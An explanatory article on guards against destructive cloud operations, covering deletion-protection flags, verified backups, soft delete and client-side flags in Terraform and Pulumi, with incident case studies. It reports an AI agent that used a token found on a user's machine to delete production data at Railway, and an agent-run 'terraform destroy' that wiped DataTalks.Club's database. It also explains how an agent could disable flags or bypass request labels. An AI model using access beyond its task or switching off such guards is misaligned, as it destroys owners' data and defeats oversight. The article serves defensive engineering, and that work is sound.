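# Precondition Guards on Destructive Operations: Deletion Protection, Verified Backups and Soft Delete

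## What a precondition guard is and what it protects

A precondition guard is a rule in a computer system that blocks, delays or limits the effect of a destructive operation unless a stated condition holds. A destructive operation is a command that deletes or overwrites data or infrastructure and may be impossible to undo, such as dropping a database or erasing a storage volume. File systems have long had such guards, and cloud providers now offer them for databases, storage and backups. AI agents that manage these systems with valid credentials are subject to the same guards, and can sometimes switch them off.

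A hypothetical small hotel keeps four years of reservations in a database called `bookings`. Deletion protection is on, and the hotel has no backup or other copy. Any principal (a person, program or agent with credentials to issue commands) can send the hosting service two commands, "turn protection off" and "delete". The outcome depends on which commands arrive and in what order.

| Commands sent | What the service does | The reservations |
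|---|---|---|
| Delete | Refuses and returns an error | Intact |
| Turn protection off | Changes one setting | Intact |
| Delete, then turn protection off | Refuses the deletion, then changes the setting | Intact |
| Turn protection off, then delete | Changes the setting, then deletes the database | Gone for good |

Turning off deletion protection destroys nothing by itself, and "delete" fails while protection is on. Loss occurs only when "delete" runs after protection is turned off. Someone who reviewed only the setting change would see routine configuration work.

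Amazon's managed database service, RDS, has real counterparts to both commands. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, in the service's manual, tells customers to make sure that deletion protection is off before they delete a database, and explains that they can turn it off in the database's settings. The change causes no outage, so the database's users would not notice it. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), RDS refuses to delete a protected database whether the request comes through the web console, the command line or the programming interface (API).

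### States, actions and guards

Some notation makes the example easier to reason about. Write s for the state of the system at a given moment: whether the data exist, whether protection is on, which copies exist, what the date is. Write a for an action that a principal requests. The guard G(s, a) is then a statement about s and a that must be true for a to run. If it is false, the service refuses the action and s stays as it was. For `bookings`:

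- G(s, delete) is true when protection is off in s.
- G(s, turn protection off) is true in every state, for any principal with permission to change settings.

In the starting state s₀, protection is on and G(s₀, delete) is false. Turning protection off leads to s₁, which differs from s₀ only in that setting. G(s₁, delete) is true, and deletion leads to s₂, where the data no longer exist. Let R(s) mean that the data can still be recovered in state s. R is true in s₀ and s₁, and false in s₂. The hotel cares about R, but the service checks only the protection setting. In s₁ the reservations are still intact, but one ordinary command is now enough to lose them.

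Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, use nearly the same notation for AI agents that change infrastructure: a safety condition P(u, s) over a proposed change u and the true current state s. Their experiments show that the timing of the check matters. They ran sixteen kinds of operation, including deletion, on a PostgreSQL database, and had another program change the record just before the write. When the application checked the state first and wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. When the condition was part of the write itself, they recorded no unsafe writes in 3,520 scripted decisions. The researchers forced the conflict every time, so the 45.5% does not estimate how often this happens in practice. It does show that an earlier check gives no protection when the state changes before the write.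 For example, a script that confirms at noon that a backup exists, then deletes the original five minutes later, has not established that the backup still exists when it deletes the original.

The same study shows a limit that applies to any guard. The team also tried five hazards outside the declared condition, and all five got past the guard. The guard on `bookings` is a simple example of this weakness. It tests only whether deletion protection is on, so once protection is off, the deletion runs even if the hotel has no backups.

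History can matter too. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' proposed actions against formal rules, includes earlier actions and prior authorisation among the facts that may decide whether an action is permissible. In the notation, such facts go into s. If s records only the current setting, a flag that the hotel's staff turned off last month, before retiring the database, looks the same as one that an agent turned off ten seconds ago. A gate (a check that allows an agent's proposed action, blocks it or sends it for approval) needs that history to treat the two cases differently. People disagree over which of the two delete commands the gate should stop.

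### What decides whether data can come back

The recovery-relevant state is the set of facts in s that determine whether lost data can be restored: the copies that exist, the settings that fix how long those copies last, and the flags that block commands that would destroy the data or the copies. It excludes facts that don't affect recovery, such as the size of the machine or the name of the database. A protection flag cannot restore lost data, but it belongs in the set because it determines which losses are possible next.

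When customers delete an RDS database, for example, AWS lets them choose whether to take a final snapshot, which is a copy of the database at that moment, and whether to keep the automated backups. Backups they keep last for the retention period in force at the time of deletion. Otherwise, RDS permanently deletes the automated backups in the same region, though copies in another region remain. Manual snapshots survive in either case. A company that deletes a database may therefore lose none of its data or all of it, depending on these two options and on what copies someone made months before. `bookings` is the extreme case, because no copy of it survives.

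A copy is necessary for recovery, but it may not be sufficient. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration after an agent's action:

- a complete record of the prior state exists, in a version history or in a copy made before the action
- the principal can already write that state back, without another person's help
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

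Under the second requirement, whether a deletion is recoverable depends on what the principal can do. RDS customers who delete a database by mistake can contact support, and AWS notes that recovery might be possible for up to six days after the request. This may help the customer, but it fails the second requirement because somebody else has to act, and neither the customer nor an agent can count on it. The third requirement applies more to messages and payments than to storage, but deletions can also fail it. A hotel that restores its deleted reservations on Tuesday cannot undo having sold the same rooms twice on Monday.

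Waghmare and Sufi work at a small company, and their classification of 536 agent tools by how far each tool's actions can be undone is a draft. One of them reviewed a sample with AI assistance, and 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. The three requirements do not depend on those ratings and are a useful test of any claim that "we have backups".

Recovery can also be partial or slow, so organisations set two targets for it. The first limits how much recent work they can lose. The *RPO* entry from NIST, the United States standards institute, defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage. *Recovery Point Objective*, from SNIA, the storage industry's association, defines it as a length of time, the longest period before a failure whose changes the organisation accepts losing. This period can be zero. The second target limits how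 long recovery takes. NIST's *RTO* entry defines the recovery time objective as the overall time that a system's components can spend in recovery before the organisation's mission suffers.

Suppose the hotel does make a backup every night at 02:00, and someone deletes `bookings` at 17:00. A restore takes six hours, so the hotel loses fifteen hours of reservations and has no booking system until 23:00. If its recovery point objective is 24 hours and its recovery time objective is eight, the outcome is unpleasant but within plan. If the recovery point objective is one hour, the backup is too old, even though it works perfectly. In general, for a newest usable copy made at time c, a deletion at time d and a restore that takes r hours, recovery meets both targets only if d − c is no longer than the recovery point objective and r is no longer than the recovery time objective. A guard that tests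 only whether a backup exists checks neither condition.

Restoring a backup can itself erase newer work. In file tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved version of the whole file recovered the original contents exactly, but it erased a colleague's later edits in both scenarios that included them. Hotel staff who spend the evening re-entering reservations by hand could lose that work in the same way when someone restores the backup.

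### Four ways to respond to a delete request

Systems that guard against deletion respond to the request in one of four ways.

- Refuse it until a setting changes. This is the deletion-protection flag of the `bookings` example. G(s, delete) is true when the flag is off.
- Refuse it until evidence of a backup exists. G(s, delete) is true when s contains a copy that passes some test. The most demanding test is for a verified backup: a copy that someone has restored and checked, and that would survive deletion of the original. RDS goes only part of the way. Its deletion command takes either a name for a final snapshot or an explicit instruction to skip one, so the caller has to choose, but skipping is a valid choice.
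- Accept it, but delay the destruction. A soft delete hides the data at once and destroys them only after a set time, the recovery window. The final destruction is the purge. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a window of 48 hours at Railway, a cloud hosting company.
- Forbid it until a date. A retention lock on stored data makes G(s, delete) false until that date arrives.

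Soft delete fits the notation less neatly than the other mechanisms because the request succeeds. It is easier to treat as two actions, a "hide" that runs immediately and a "purge" that has its own guard. In the simplest design, that guard is true once the recovery window ends.

In practice, the guards differ in what a principal must do to meet the condition and in how doing so affects the data. Turning off a flag takes one command and leaves the data more exposed. Meeting a backup requirement means making a copy, so the data are safer even if the deletion goes ahead. A recovery window or a lock requires only waiting, provided that nobody has permission to shorten it. A lock keeps the data in place throughout the wait, while a recovery window helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the window closes.

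### Older guards on the command line

Programmers have used small guards of this sort for decades. The *rmdir* entry in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, part of the standard for Unix-like systems, specifies that the function removes a directory only if it is empty. Otherwise the function must fail with an error and leave the directory unchanged. *rmdir* originated in 4.2 BSD, an early version of Unix.

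`rmdir` checks a directory's contents and removes it only if it is empty, so the removal loses no files. A user has to delete or move any files first, so any destruction happens before `rmdir` runs. With `bookings`, by contrast, the preparatory step is harmless and the final command causes the loss.

Git, which most software teams use to track versions of their code, offers a closer parallel. A branch in Git is a named line of work. According to the Git manual (2025), an ordinary branch deletion requires the branch to be fully merged into its upstream branch, or into the current branch if it has no upstream. This condition tests state that matters for recovery, since merged work remains reachable from another branch. In an exercise from Git-Mastery, a set of online lessons, the learner deletes a merged branch and sees that only the branch's name is gone and every commit (saved version) remains.

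Git also has a forcing option, which deletes the branch whether or not it is merged. G takes the action as well as the state because, in the same s, it is false for the plain deletion and true for the forced one. Forcing also combines the two steps of the `bookings` example into a single command, so there is no earlier change of setting for anyone to notice. If a plain deletion fails because the branch is unmerged, Git's error message includes the forced command as a hint for users who are sure. Git-Mastery has its learners copy the identifier of the branch's last commit before they force the deletion, but the error message doesn't include this advice.

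### How an agent's command reaches the guard

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell or a cloud interface. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and its arguments, a program around the model makes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to generate its next step. The program returns refusals the same way, so the model also uses an error that reads "deletion protection is on", or a hint such as Git's, to work out what to try next.

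The cloud interface checks the credential that comes with the request. Many interfaces use bearer tokens, which are strings of characters that work somewhat like a door key. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that any party in possession of such a token can use it to reach the resources it covers. Possession of the token does not show whether the holder is an engineer, a nightly script or an agent.

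Abdelwahab's article on Railway's own blog responds to an incident in which an agent found a token on a user's machine and deleted a customer's production data, which Railway later recovered. Abdelwahab explains that the request was authenticated, so the API carried it out as it would a request from a command-line tool or an automated deployment pipeline. The token also gave access to the customer's whole account, far more than the agent's work required.

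A guard addresses whether a command could be undone, while valid credentials establish only that a principal may issue it. However, if the same credentials also let the principal change the guard's settings, the guard holds only until the principal does so.

Some providers have begun to mark agents' requests. AWS's managed servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, automatically add two labels to requests that come through them. According to AWS, customers can use these labels to write access rules that treat AI-driven and human-initiated actions differently. For instance, a customer could let staff turn off deletion protection but deny the same change to any request that comes through those servers. However, if an agent sends a request from an ordinary shell, using a token it found in a file, the request carries no label because it doesn't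 pass through the managed servers.

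## Deletion-protection flags

A deletion-protection flag applies to every user, unlike permissions, which depend on who sends the request. AWS China (2023) describes the flag in DynamoDB, Amazon's service for storing data in tables, as blocking deletion whatever permissions the user has. Even an administrator with full rights must turn the flag off before deleting the table, but in most services anyone who can edit the resource can turn it off.

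### One delete request to Amazon RDS

If the hotel hosts `bookings` on RDS with the deletion-protection flag on, a script that tries to delete the database gets an error. According to AWS, somebody can then turn the flag off with the same kind of request that changes the database's other settings, but the script has to send its delete request again to delete the database.

The error message can also include the change needed. For Aurora, Amazon's clustered database, the message includes an instruction to modify the cluster and disable deletion protection, as quoted in AWS's *How do I troubleshoot issues when I try to delete an Aurora DB cluster?*

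People who delete an RDS database in the web console must also type "delete me" to confirm. AWS lists no such step for the command line or the API, so only the flag applies to a script or an agent.

The default setting for deletion protection on a new RDS database depends on how it was created. According to the RDS manual, the flag is on by default for databases created in the console. AWS's *CreateDBInstance* lists the default as off for the API, so an agent that creates a database that way leaves deletion protection off unless its request turns it on.

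In Aurora, the flag applies to the cluster, which holds the data, not to the database instances that serve queries. Users can delete instances while the cluster's flag is on, although AWS notes that the console returns an error for the last one. Deleting an instance leaves the data intact but can interrupt service: if the instance handles writes, Aurora promotes another in its place, and the switch causes downtime.

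### The same idea at other providers

The table below compares RDS deletion protection with four similar guards. AWS's *Change instance termination protection* covers EC2, which rents out virtual machines called instances. AWS's *How to use deletion protection to enhance your Amazon DynamoDB table protection strategy* covers DynamoDB, and Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* covers Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes the locks in its Azure cloud. The Azure default comes from Cloudaware, a cloud-management company.

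| Guard | Default | Where the check runs | Permission that lifts it | Examples of what it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion protection | On if created in the console, off if created through the API | In RDS, for console, command line and API | Modify the database | Data deleted through a database connection |
| EC2 termination protection | Off | In the EC2 API, which the console also uses | Modify the instance's attributes | Some shutdowns from inside the machine, automatic scaling, scheduled AWS events |
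| DynamoDB deletion protection | Off | In DynamoDB | Update the table | Items deleted from within the table |
| Cloud SQL deletion protection | On if created in the console or with Terraform, otherwise off | In Cloud SQL | Update the instance | Backup deletion, project deletion, deletion over billing problems |
| Azure resource lock | No lock | In Azure's management interface | Manage locks, which the Owner role includes | Data inside the resource, cancellation of the subscription |

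AWS left DynamoDB's flag off by default to avoid disrupting customers' existing workflows and scripts. This is reasonable, since a nightly job that deletes temporary tables would otherwise start to fail. But it leaves a table unprotected until somebody decides the table is important enough to turn the flag on.

Unlike the others, Azure does not let a user who can edit a locked database remove the lock without a separate permission to manage locks. Google says that changing the flag in Cloud SQL requires only permission to edit the instance.

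The guards also differ in whether they cover new resources automatically. An administrator can lock a whole Azure subscription or a resource group (a set of resources managed together), and everything inside inherits the lock, including resources added later. Cloud SQL's flag protects one instance at a time. A clone copies the flag from its source, but a read replica (a copy that serves queries) does not. A company that relies on per-resource flags has to keep checking that new resources have them.

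Some organisations build a similar guard from access rules. AWS's *How do I turn on accidental delete protection for my DynamoDB tables?* gives the example of a company-wide rule that denies deletion of any table with a "production" tag, a text label on the resource. Someone has to remove the tag before deleting the table, so the tag works as a deletion-protection flag. A reviewer who sees only a label change could easily miss this.

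### Flags enforced by a client tool

All the guards in the table run on the provider's side. Infrastructure management tools have their own flags, which run on an engineer's computer or in a deployment pipeline. Each of these flags covers only changes made through its own tool.

HashiCorp's Terraform is a widely used example. Users describe each resource in a block of text in a configuration file, and Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of the real resources it manages. It compares the configuration with the state and produces a plan, which lists what it will create, change and destroy. A person or a pipeline then applies the plan.

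The hotel could add a rule called `prevent_destroy` to the block for its database:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "bookings" {
  # engine, size and other settings
  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

With `prevent_destroy` set, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the database. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* recommends it as a guard against accidental replacement. Providers cannot change certain settings on an existing resource, so when an engineer edits one of them, Terraform destroys the resource and creates a new one. The engineer may not realise that a one-line edit would replace a full database with an empty one.

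However, the rule exists only in the configuration, and Terraform does not copy it to the state. Deleting the whole block therefore also deletes the rule. Terraform then has a record of a real database with no matching configuration, so it normally destroys the database. HashiCorp's *Destroy a resource* lists removing the block as an ordinary way to delete something. An agent that tidies a configuration file could therefore remove the guard and request the deletion in one edit, which takes effect when someone applies the new plan.

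The plan still lists the destruction, so a person who reads the plan, or a program that searches it for destroy actions, can stop it. One contributor to *Upgrading AWS RDS instance size, should I be using Terraform?*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, prefers an automated check and ranks `prevent_destroy` as the last option. They warn that the company must run Terraform in an enforced pipeline, or someone could forget the check and apply a harmful plan.

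HashiCorp advises using `prevent_destroy` sparingly because it blocks some legitimate changes. The setting also accepts only a fixed value, so a company that uses one configuration for both test and production can't use a variable to turn it on only in production.

Pulumi, a competing tool, has a `protect` option. According to Pulumi's *Resource option*, any deployment that tries to delete a protected resource for any reason fails. The option is off by default, and resources inherit it from their parent unless the user overrides it. Unlike Terraform, Pulumi records the protection in its state, so the protection remains if somebody deletes the resource's code. The user must unprotect the resource before deleting it in a later update.

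This makes accidental deletion harder, but the state is not a permanent safeguard either. If a program still declares the resource but omits the `protect` option, Pulumi removes the protection the next time the program runs. Pulumi also documents a command that removes protection from one resource or all of them.

The next table applies the RDS flag and the two client-side flags to `bookings`. In each column, only the guard named at the top is on.

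| What happens | RDS flag | Terraform `prevent_destroy` | Pulumi `protect` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A configuration change would replace the database | RDS refuses the deletion | Terraform rejects the plan | Pulumi returns an error |
| Someone removes the database from the configuration and deploys | RDS refuses the deletion | Terraform destroys the database | Pulumi returns an error |
| Someone requests deletion in the AWS console | RDS refuses the deletion | No effect, because Terraform is not involved | No effect, because Pulumi is not involved |
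| Someone drops every table through a database connection | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A client-side flag can stop a mistake earlier, at the planning stage, while the RDS flag covers more routes. The hotel can use both.

Using them together can also cause confusion. In *Disable_api_termination not honored on destroy of AWS EC2 instance*, another thread on HashiCorp's forum, Mike Plemmons reported that he could not terminate a protected instance from the console or the command line, but Terraform destroyed it. According to the reply, users disagreed about whether the setting should stop Terraform, and Terraform's AWS plugin treated it as protection against other tools. Plemmons also found that Terraform could not destroy a load balancer with deletion protection on, so the behaviour was inconsistent within AWS. The thread is undated, and later versions of the plugin may behave differently.

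A deletion can also fail when protection appears to be off. A Pulumi user, bored-kangaroo-88486 (2025), could not delete a Cloud SQL database even after turning its protection off and confirming the change in Google's console. The user's code contained two settings with similar names, `deletionProtection` and `deletionProtectionEnabled`. The flag in Google's API is `deletionProtectionEnabled`. The other is a client-side flag, which users must set to false and apply with an update before they can delete the instance, according to Pulumi's *DatabaseInstance* (2026). Counting `protect`, one database can have three flags, so an engineer or a gate that checks only one may wrongly predict whether a deletion will succeed.

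### What a flag does not cover

Cloud providers separate requests that manage a resource from requests that use it. Microsoft calls these the control plane and the data plane. Creating or deleting a database server is a control-plane operation, while adding or deleting rows is a data-plane operation. Azure's locks apply only to control-plane operations, so even the stricter lock, which makes a resource read-only, doesn't stop users from deleting data in a locked SQL server's databases.

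The same division explains how the hotel could lose its reservations with deletion protection on. An agent with the database password connects to `bookings` and drops the table that holds them. This command goes to the database software, so RDS receives no delete request for the flag to block, and the database itself remains. In the notation used earlier, G(s, delete) is still false because the flag is on, but R(s) is also false.

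Sometimes the same deletion is available on both the control plane and the data plane. Azure, for example, has an operation on each plane that deletes a shared folder. A lock on the storage account blocks the control-plane operation, which Microsoft recommends, but the data-plane operation still succeeds.

A flag on a database doesn't protect its backups. Google says users can delete a Cloud SQL backup while the instance's flag is on. The flag blocks deletion of the database but not changes to its settings, including the flag itself. On RDS, for example, setting the backup retention period to zero days disables automated backups. Losing the backups has no visible effect while the database is running, so people may not notice until they need one.

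Encryption creates a similar dependency. If the hotel encrypts `bookings` and its backups with one key, and somebody destroys the only copy of that key, the data remains in storage but nobody can read it. The key is a separate resource, often in a separate service. A flag on the database doesn't protect it, so the key needs its own guard.

Google's deletion-protection flag does not stop someone from deleting the project that contains the protected instance. Azure handles one version of this problem better, because it refuses to delete any part of a resource group that contains even one locked resource. The lock doesn't prevent someone from cancelling the subscription, but Azure then deactivates the resources and deletes them permanently only after a waiting period.

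EC2's flag also does not prevent AWS's automatic scaling service from terminating an instance that is unhealthy or no longer needed. Customers who need that protection have to turn on a separate setting. The flag also does not apply when software inside the instance shuts it down, if the owner has configured shutdown to terminate the instance.

### Does a flag only add friction?

A deletion-protection flag can prevent some mistaken deletions even when the principal deleting the resource is able to turn the flag off. Many deletions are mistakes, and the person or program making the mistake does not always take that extra step. For a principal who is determined to delete, the flag does little more than add the step.

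Let p be the share of mistaken delete requests in which the principal also turns the flag off. The flag then prevents a share 1 − p of the losses those requests would have caused. The claim that the flag adds only friction is true only if p is 1, as it is for a script that turns off protection before every deletion. For a simple script that stops at the first error, p is 0. For people and agents who read the refusal, p is somewhere in between, depending on whether they respond by checking the target or just turning the flag off.

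Three common errors show where p is likely to be low.

Deletion protection can catch a command aimed at the wrong database, such as when a staff member means to delete `bookings-test` but enters `bookings`. If only the production database is protected, the refusal is a strong sign that something is wrong. Protecting every test database too makes the refusal a much weaker sign, because staff get used to turning protection off.

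**Stale plan.** On Monday an engineer lists ten databases with no recent traffic, to be deleted by a script on Friday. On Wednesday a colleague starts using one of them and turns on its deletion-protection flag. RDS checks the flag when the script asks to delete that database, and rejects the request. This avoids the problem with early checks that Zheng and colleagues measured. But the flag does not detect that the list is out of date, so the script would have deleted the database if the colleague had not turned the flag on.

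A script that deletes hundreds of resources leaves little chance to examine each one. Flags can save the important ones, though the results can still be surprising. AWS gives an example of one request to terminate four EC2 instances, two in each of two Availability Zones (separate locations within a region), where only instance 3 is protected.

| Instance | Zone | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
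| 1 | A | Off | Terminated |
| 2 | A | Off | Terminated |
| 3 | B | On | Survives |
| 4 | B | Off | Survives, because it shares a zone with instance 3 |

EC2 reports that the request failed, although two of the machines are gone, so a person or agent should check what still exists before trying again. A bulk cleanup can also include removing the guards, since DynamoDB's console lets users turn off deletion protection for many tables at once.

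A flag protects much less against an agent that is confident but wrong. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that `bookings` is left over from an old project. The refusal contains no evidence against that conclusion, and turning off protection is a normal part of retiring a database, so the agent may turn it off and delete `bookings`. An attacker with stolen credentials would do the same.

Even then, the extra step leaves a trace. *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* (2024), a detection rule from the security company Elastic, raises an alert when somebody turns off the RDS flag, because attackers may do this before destroying data. The alert is useful if the deletion comes hours later, but if it comes ten seconds later, the alert mainly helps people investigate the loss.

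Flags also have drawbacks that affect how many people use them. In *Unable to delete RDS Instance Due to Delete Protection + Storage Full*, a customer had replaced a full database and wanted to delete the old one. The customer could not turn off protection, because any change to the settings also triggered an upgrade, which failed for lack of space. Azure's locks can also harm recovery. Its virtual machine backup service supports up to 18 restore points and must delete old ones. A lock on the resource group that holds them prevents this, so new backups fail.

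When a deletion-protection flag works, it can be more useful than a backup. AWS notes that restoring a large DynamoDB table can take several hours, while a refused deletion causes no interruption.

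## Requiring a verified recent backup

Unlike a deletion-protection flag, a backup requirement tests the backup copies. It allows a deletion only if somebody could restore the data afterwards, so its condition is close to R(s), the recoverability of the data.

### Five conditions on one copy

Suppose a principal asks to delete a database at time d, and let s′ be the state that the deletion would produce. The guard is true if at least one backup, made at time c, meets every condition in this table.

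| Condition | What must be true of the backup | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | d − c is no longer than the recovery point objective | The restored database lacks too much recent work |
| Complete | It contains all the data that users need from the original | Some tables or files are missing after the restore |
| Independent | It still exists in s′ | One command destroys the original and the copy |
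| Retained | It lasts until at least d + n + r, where n is the time until somebody notices the loss and r is the time a restore takes | The copy expires before anyone uses it |
| Tested | Someone has restored it and checked the result | The copy turns out to be unreadable or empty |

A single backup has to meet all five conditions. If the hotel has a tested backup of `bookings` from last month and an untested one from last night, every condition holds for at least one backup, but the guard should still block the operation. A guard that runs five separate searches ("is there a recent backup?", "is there a tested backup?") would wrongly allow it.

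The retention period is hard to set because nobody knows n in advance. Suppose the hotel deletes an archive of old conference bookings on 1 March and keeps its backups for seven days. If the accountant first looks for the archive on 20 March, the last copy will have expired twelve days earlier. A sensible value for n is the longest time that normally passes between uses of the data, which for an annual report is a year.

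Backups also vary in how independent they are. A copy may survive the deletion of the database but not of the cloud account, or it may survive both but depend on the same encryption key. The table covers only the requested deletion. A company worried about what an agent might do next needs copies that the agent's credentials cannot delete.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, wrote about the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the name alexeyondata, and later gave Rootly an interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

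Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to AWS. Claude Code recommended a separate Terraform setup for the new site. Grigorev added it to the existing setup instead, which also managed the course platform, because sharing a private network would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. The deletion followed on the evening of Thursday 26 February:

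1. At about 22:00 he began deploying the changes. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, so it started to create all of it again. Grigorev expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. He stopped the run, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile he fetched an archive of his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it.
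3. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice. Terraform's record now described the real course platform.
4. The agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates and proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state. Grigorev thought that meant the duplicates and let it run. By about 23:00 the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers were gone.

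Claude Code was running with its permission checks off, but Grigorev told Rootly that he saw the destroy command and agreed to it. His approval did not help because he was wrong about what the state file contained.

He did not panic at first because he knew RDS made a backup every night at 02:00. The RDS event log listed that morning's backup, but the snapshot was missing. AWS support then confirmed that the database and all its snapshots were gone, and that the request had been to delete everything. In the interview, Grigorev concluded that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups, but AWS deletes only the automated backups that the caller has not chosen to keep.

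Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. AWS had kept a copy that he could not see, and restored it to his account about 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of students' answers had 1,943,200 rows.

### What a gate would have found at 23:00

The newest backup was from 02:00, so d − c was 21 hours. Restoring from it could lose 21 hours of submissions. Grigorev reports that all the homework assignments were visible afterwards, but he doesn't say how much students had submitted during those hours.

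The backup met a recovery point objective of 24 hours. With nightly backups, the potential data loss grows from zero just after one backup to 24 hours just before the next, and 23:00 is close to the worst time of day to lose data. Hourly backups would have limited the loss to one hour.

The backup's age was a smaller problem than its lack of independence and restore testing. The same request deleted the backup, and Grigorev writes that he had not fully tested the restore path. A gate that applied all five conditions would have refused the deletion, but one that checked only for a backup less than a day old would have allowed it.

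A restore test alone would not have saved the snapshot, which could have passed a test at 03:00 and still disappeared at 23:00.

Grigorev's new arrangements address both failures. While he waited for AWS, he built a nightly test:

- RDS makes its usual backup at 02:00.
- At about 03:00 a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
- A second program runs a simple read query on the new database, such as counting the rows in one table.
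- If the query succeeds, the workflow stops the new database but keeps it, so he pays for storage and not for computing. It then deletes the copy from the night before.

The test therefore leaves a recently restored copy that he can start if production fails. He also exports the data every night to Amazon's S3 file storage. Neither the database nor Terraform's state controls those files, and S3 keeps earlier versions of any deleted file. He also turned on deletion protection in both AWS and Terraform.

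The exports are independent of the database and of Terraform, but apparently not of the cloud account. Grigorev kept his projects in one AWS account because he works alone and did not want the extra administration. Credentials with full rights over that account could still reach both the database and the exports.

### Backups that existed on paper

Grigorev's backup existed until the deletion. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, discovered during an emergency that its main backups had never been made.

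GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a primary database server with a standby copy. The standby had fallen too far behind to catch up, so an engineer meant to empty its data directory and copy the primary again. The engineer ran the deletion on the primary by mistake and stopped it after a second or two. GitLab (2017) reported in its first post on the incident that only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB was left.

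On paper, GitLab had four ways to recover.

| Procedure | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export of the database to S3 | The storage was empty |
| Daily disk snapshot, loaded into a test environment | It worked, but the scheduled copy was almost 24 hours old |
| Azure disk snapshots | On for the file servers, off for the database servers |
| Replication to the standby | Broken, and the engineers had already emptied the standby |

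The export failed because GitLab's database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, but the export ran on a different server that defaulted to the tools for version 9.2. Those tools stop with an error when the versions differ. The system emailed failure notices, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. The failure went unnoticed because nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

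GitLab recovered using an extra snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken by hand about six hours before the deletion, for unrelated database load-balancing work. The snapshot reduced the loss from almost a day of changes to about six hours' worth, which GitLab estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

Even the copy GitLab happened to have was incomplete. When GitLab loads a snapshot into its test environment, it removes the webhooks (automatic messages to other services) so that the test system doesn't send them by accident. Engineers had to recover the webhooks from a separate copy of the snapshot. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment used cheap disks.

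A guard that checked only GitLab's configuration would have found a daily export scheduled and allowed the deletion. Listing the contents of the storage would have caught the problem.

GitLab's plans afterwards included automatic restore tests, monitoring of the backups and an owner for data durability. It also began taking the disk snapshots every hour. When the company published the postmortem, the database exports were late again because they ran on a standby that engineers were still rebuilding. This time, a new public dashboard showed that the latest exports were three days old.

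The postmortem also argues for requiring backups over blocking commands. A safer version of the deletion command would have protected GitLab only against that one command, not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. A working restore helps with all of them.

### A lost television season

A loss reported in October 2026 also involved a failed backup, but the evidence that an AI agent caused it is weak. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the culprit was an AI agent with access to the production company Mastiff's server.

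According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. Later TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* also treats the role of AI as disputed.

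The backup failure is better established because TV4 itself reported it, although the channel has not explained what went wrong. The raw footage survived, so the season can be rebuilt, but one of Aftonbladet's sources put the lost work at several hundred days. A guard that accepted the raw footage as a backup of the season would have tested the wrong thing, because the footage, though complete, contains none of the editing.

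Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds a general warning that RAID, which spreads data over several disks, protects against a failed drive but not against an accidental deletion, because the deletion applies to the whole set. A live database replica has the same weakness if it copies every change, including unwanted ones.

### Making the copy as part of the deletion

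A system can avoid relying on an older backup by making a copy at the moment of deletion. RDS offers this as the final snapshot. If the hotel deletes `bookings` at 17:00 with a final snapshot, the period of data it could lose falls from fifteen hours to almost nothing. RDS keeps the snapshot until somebody deletes it and charges for the storage.

A final snapshot is recent, survives the deletion and has no expiry date. But nobody has tested it, and it copies whatever the database contains when it is taken. If an agent empties the tables at 16:00 and deletes the database an hour later, the final snapshot will contain only empty tables.

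There are ordinary reasons to skip the final snapshot. A test database may contain nothing worth storing. Taking the snapshot also affects how long deletion takes, and AWS suggests making a manual snapshot beforehand to shorten it. In other cases a final snapshot is impossible, because RDS can only take one when the database is in its normal "Available" state. A gate that always required a final snapshot would therefore block someone from deleting a database because it is broken. The gate could instead accept another backup that meets the five conditions, or send the request to a person.

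A gate can also determine from the options in an RDS deletion request which copies will exist in s′, but a gate that reads shell commands may never receive those options. In the DataTalks.Club case, the agent ran `terraform destroy`, and Terraform sent the detailed request to AWS.

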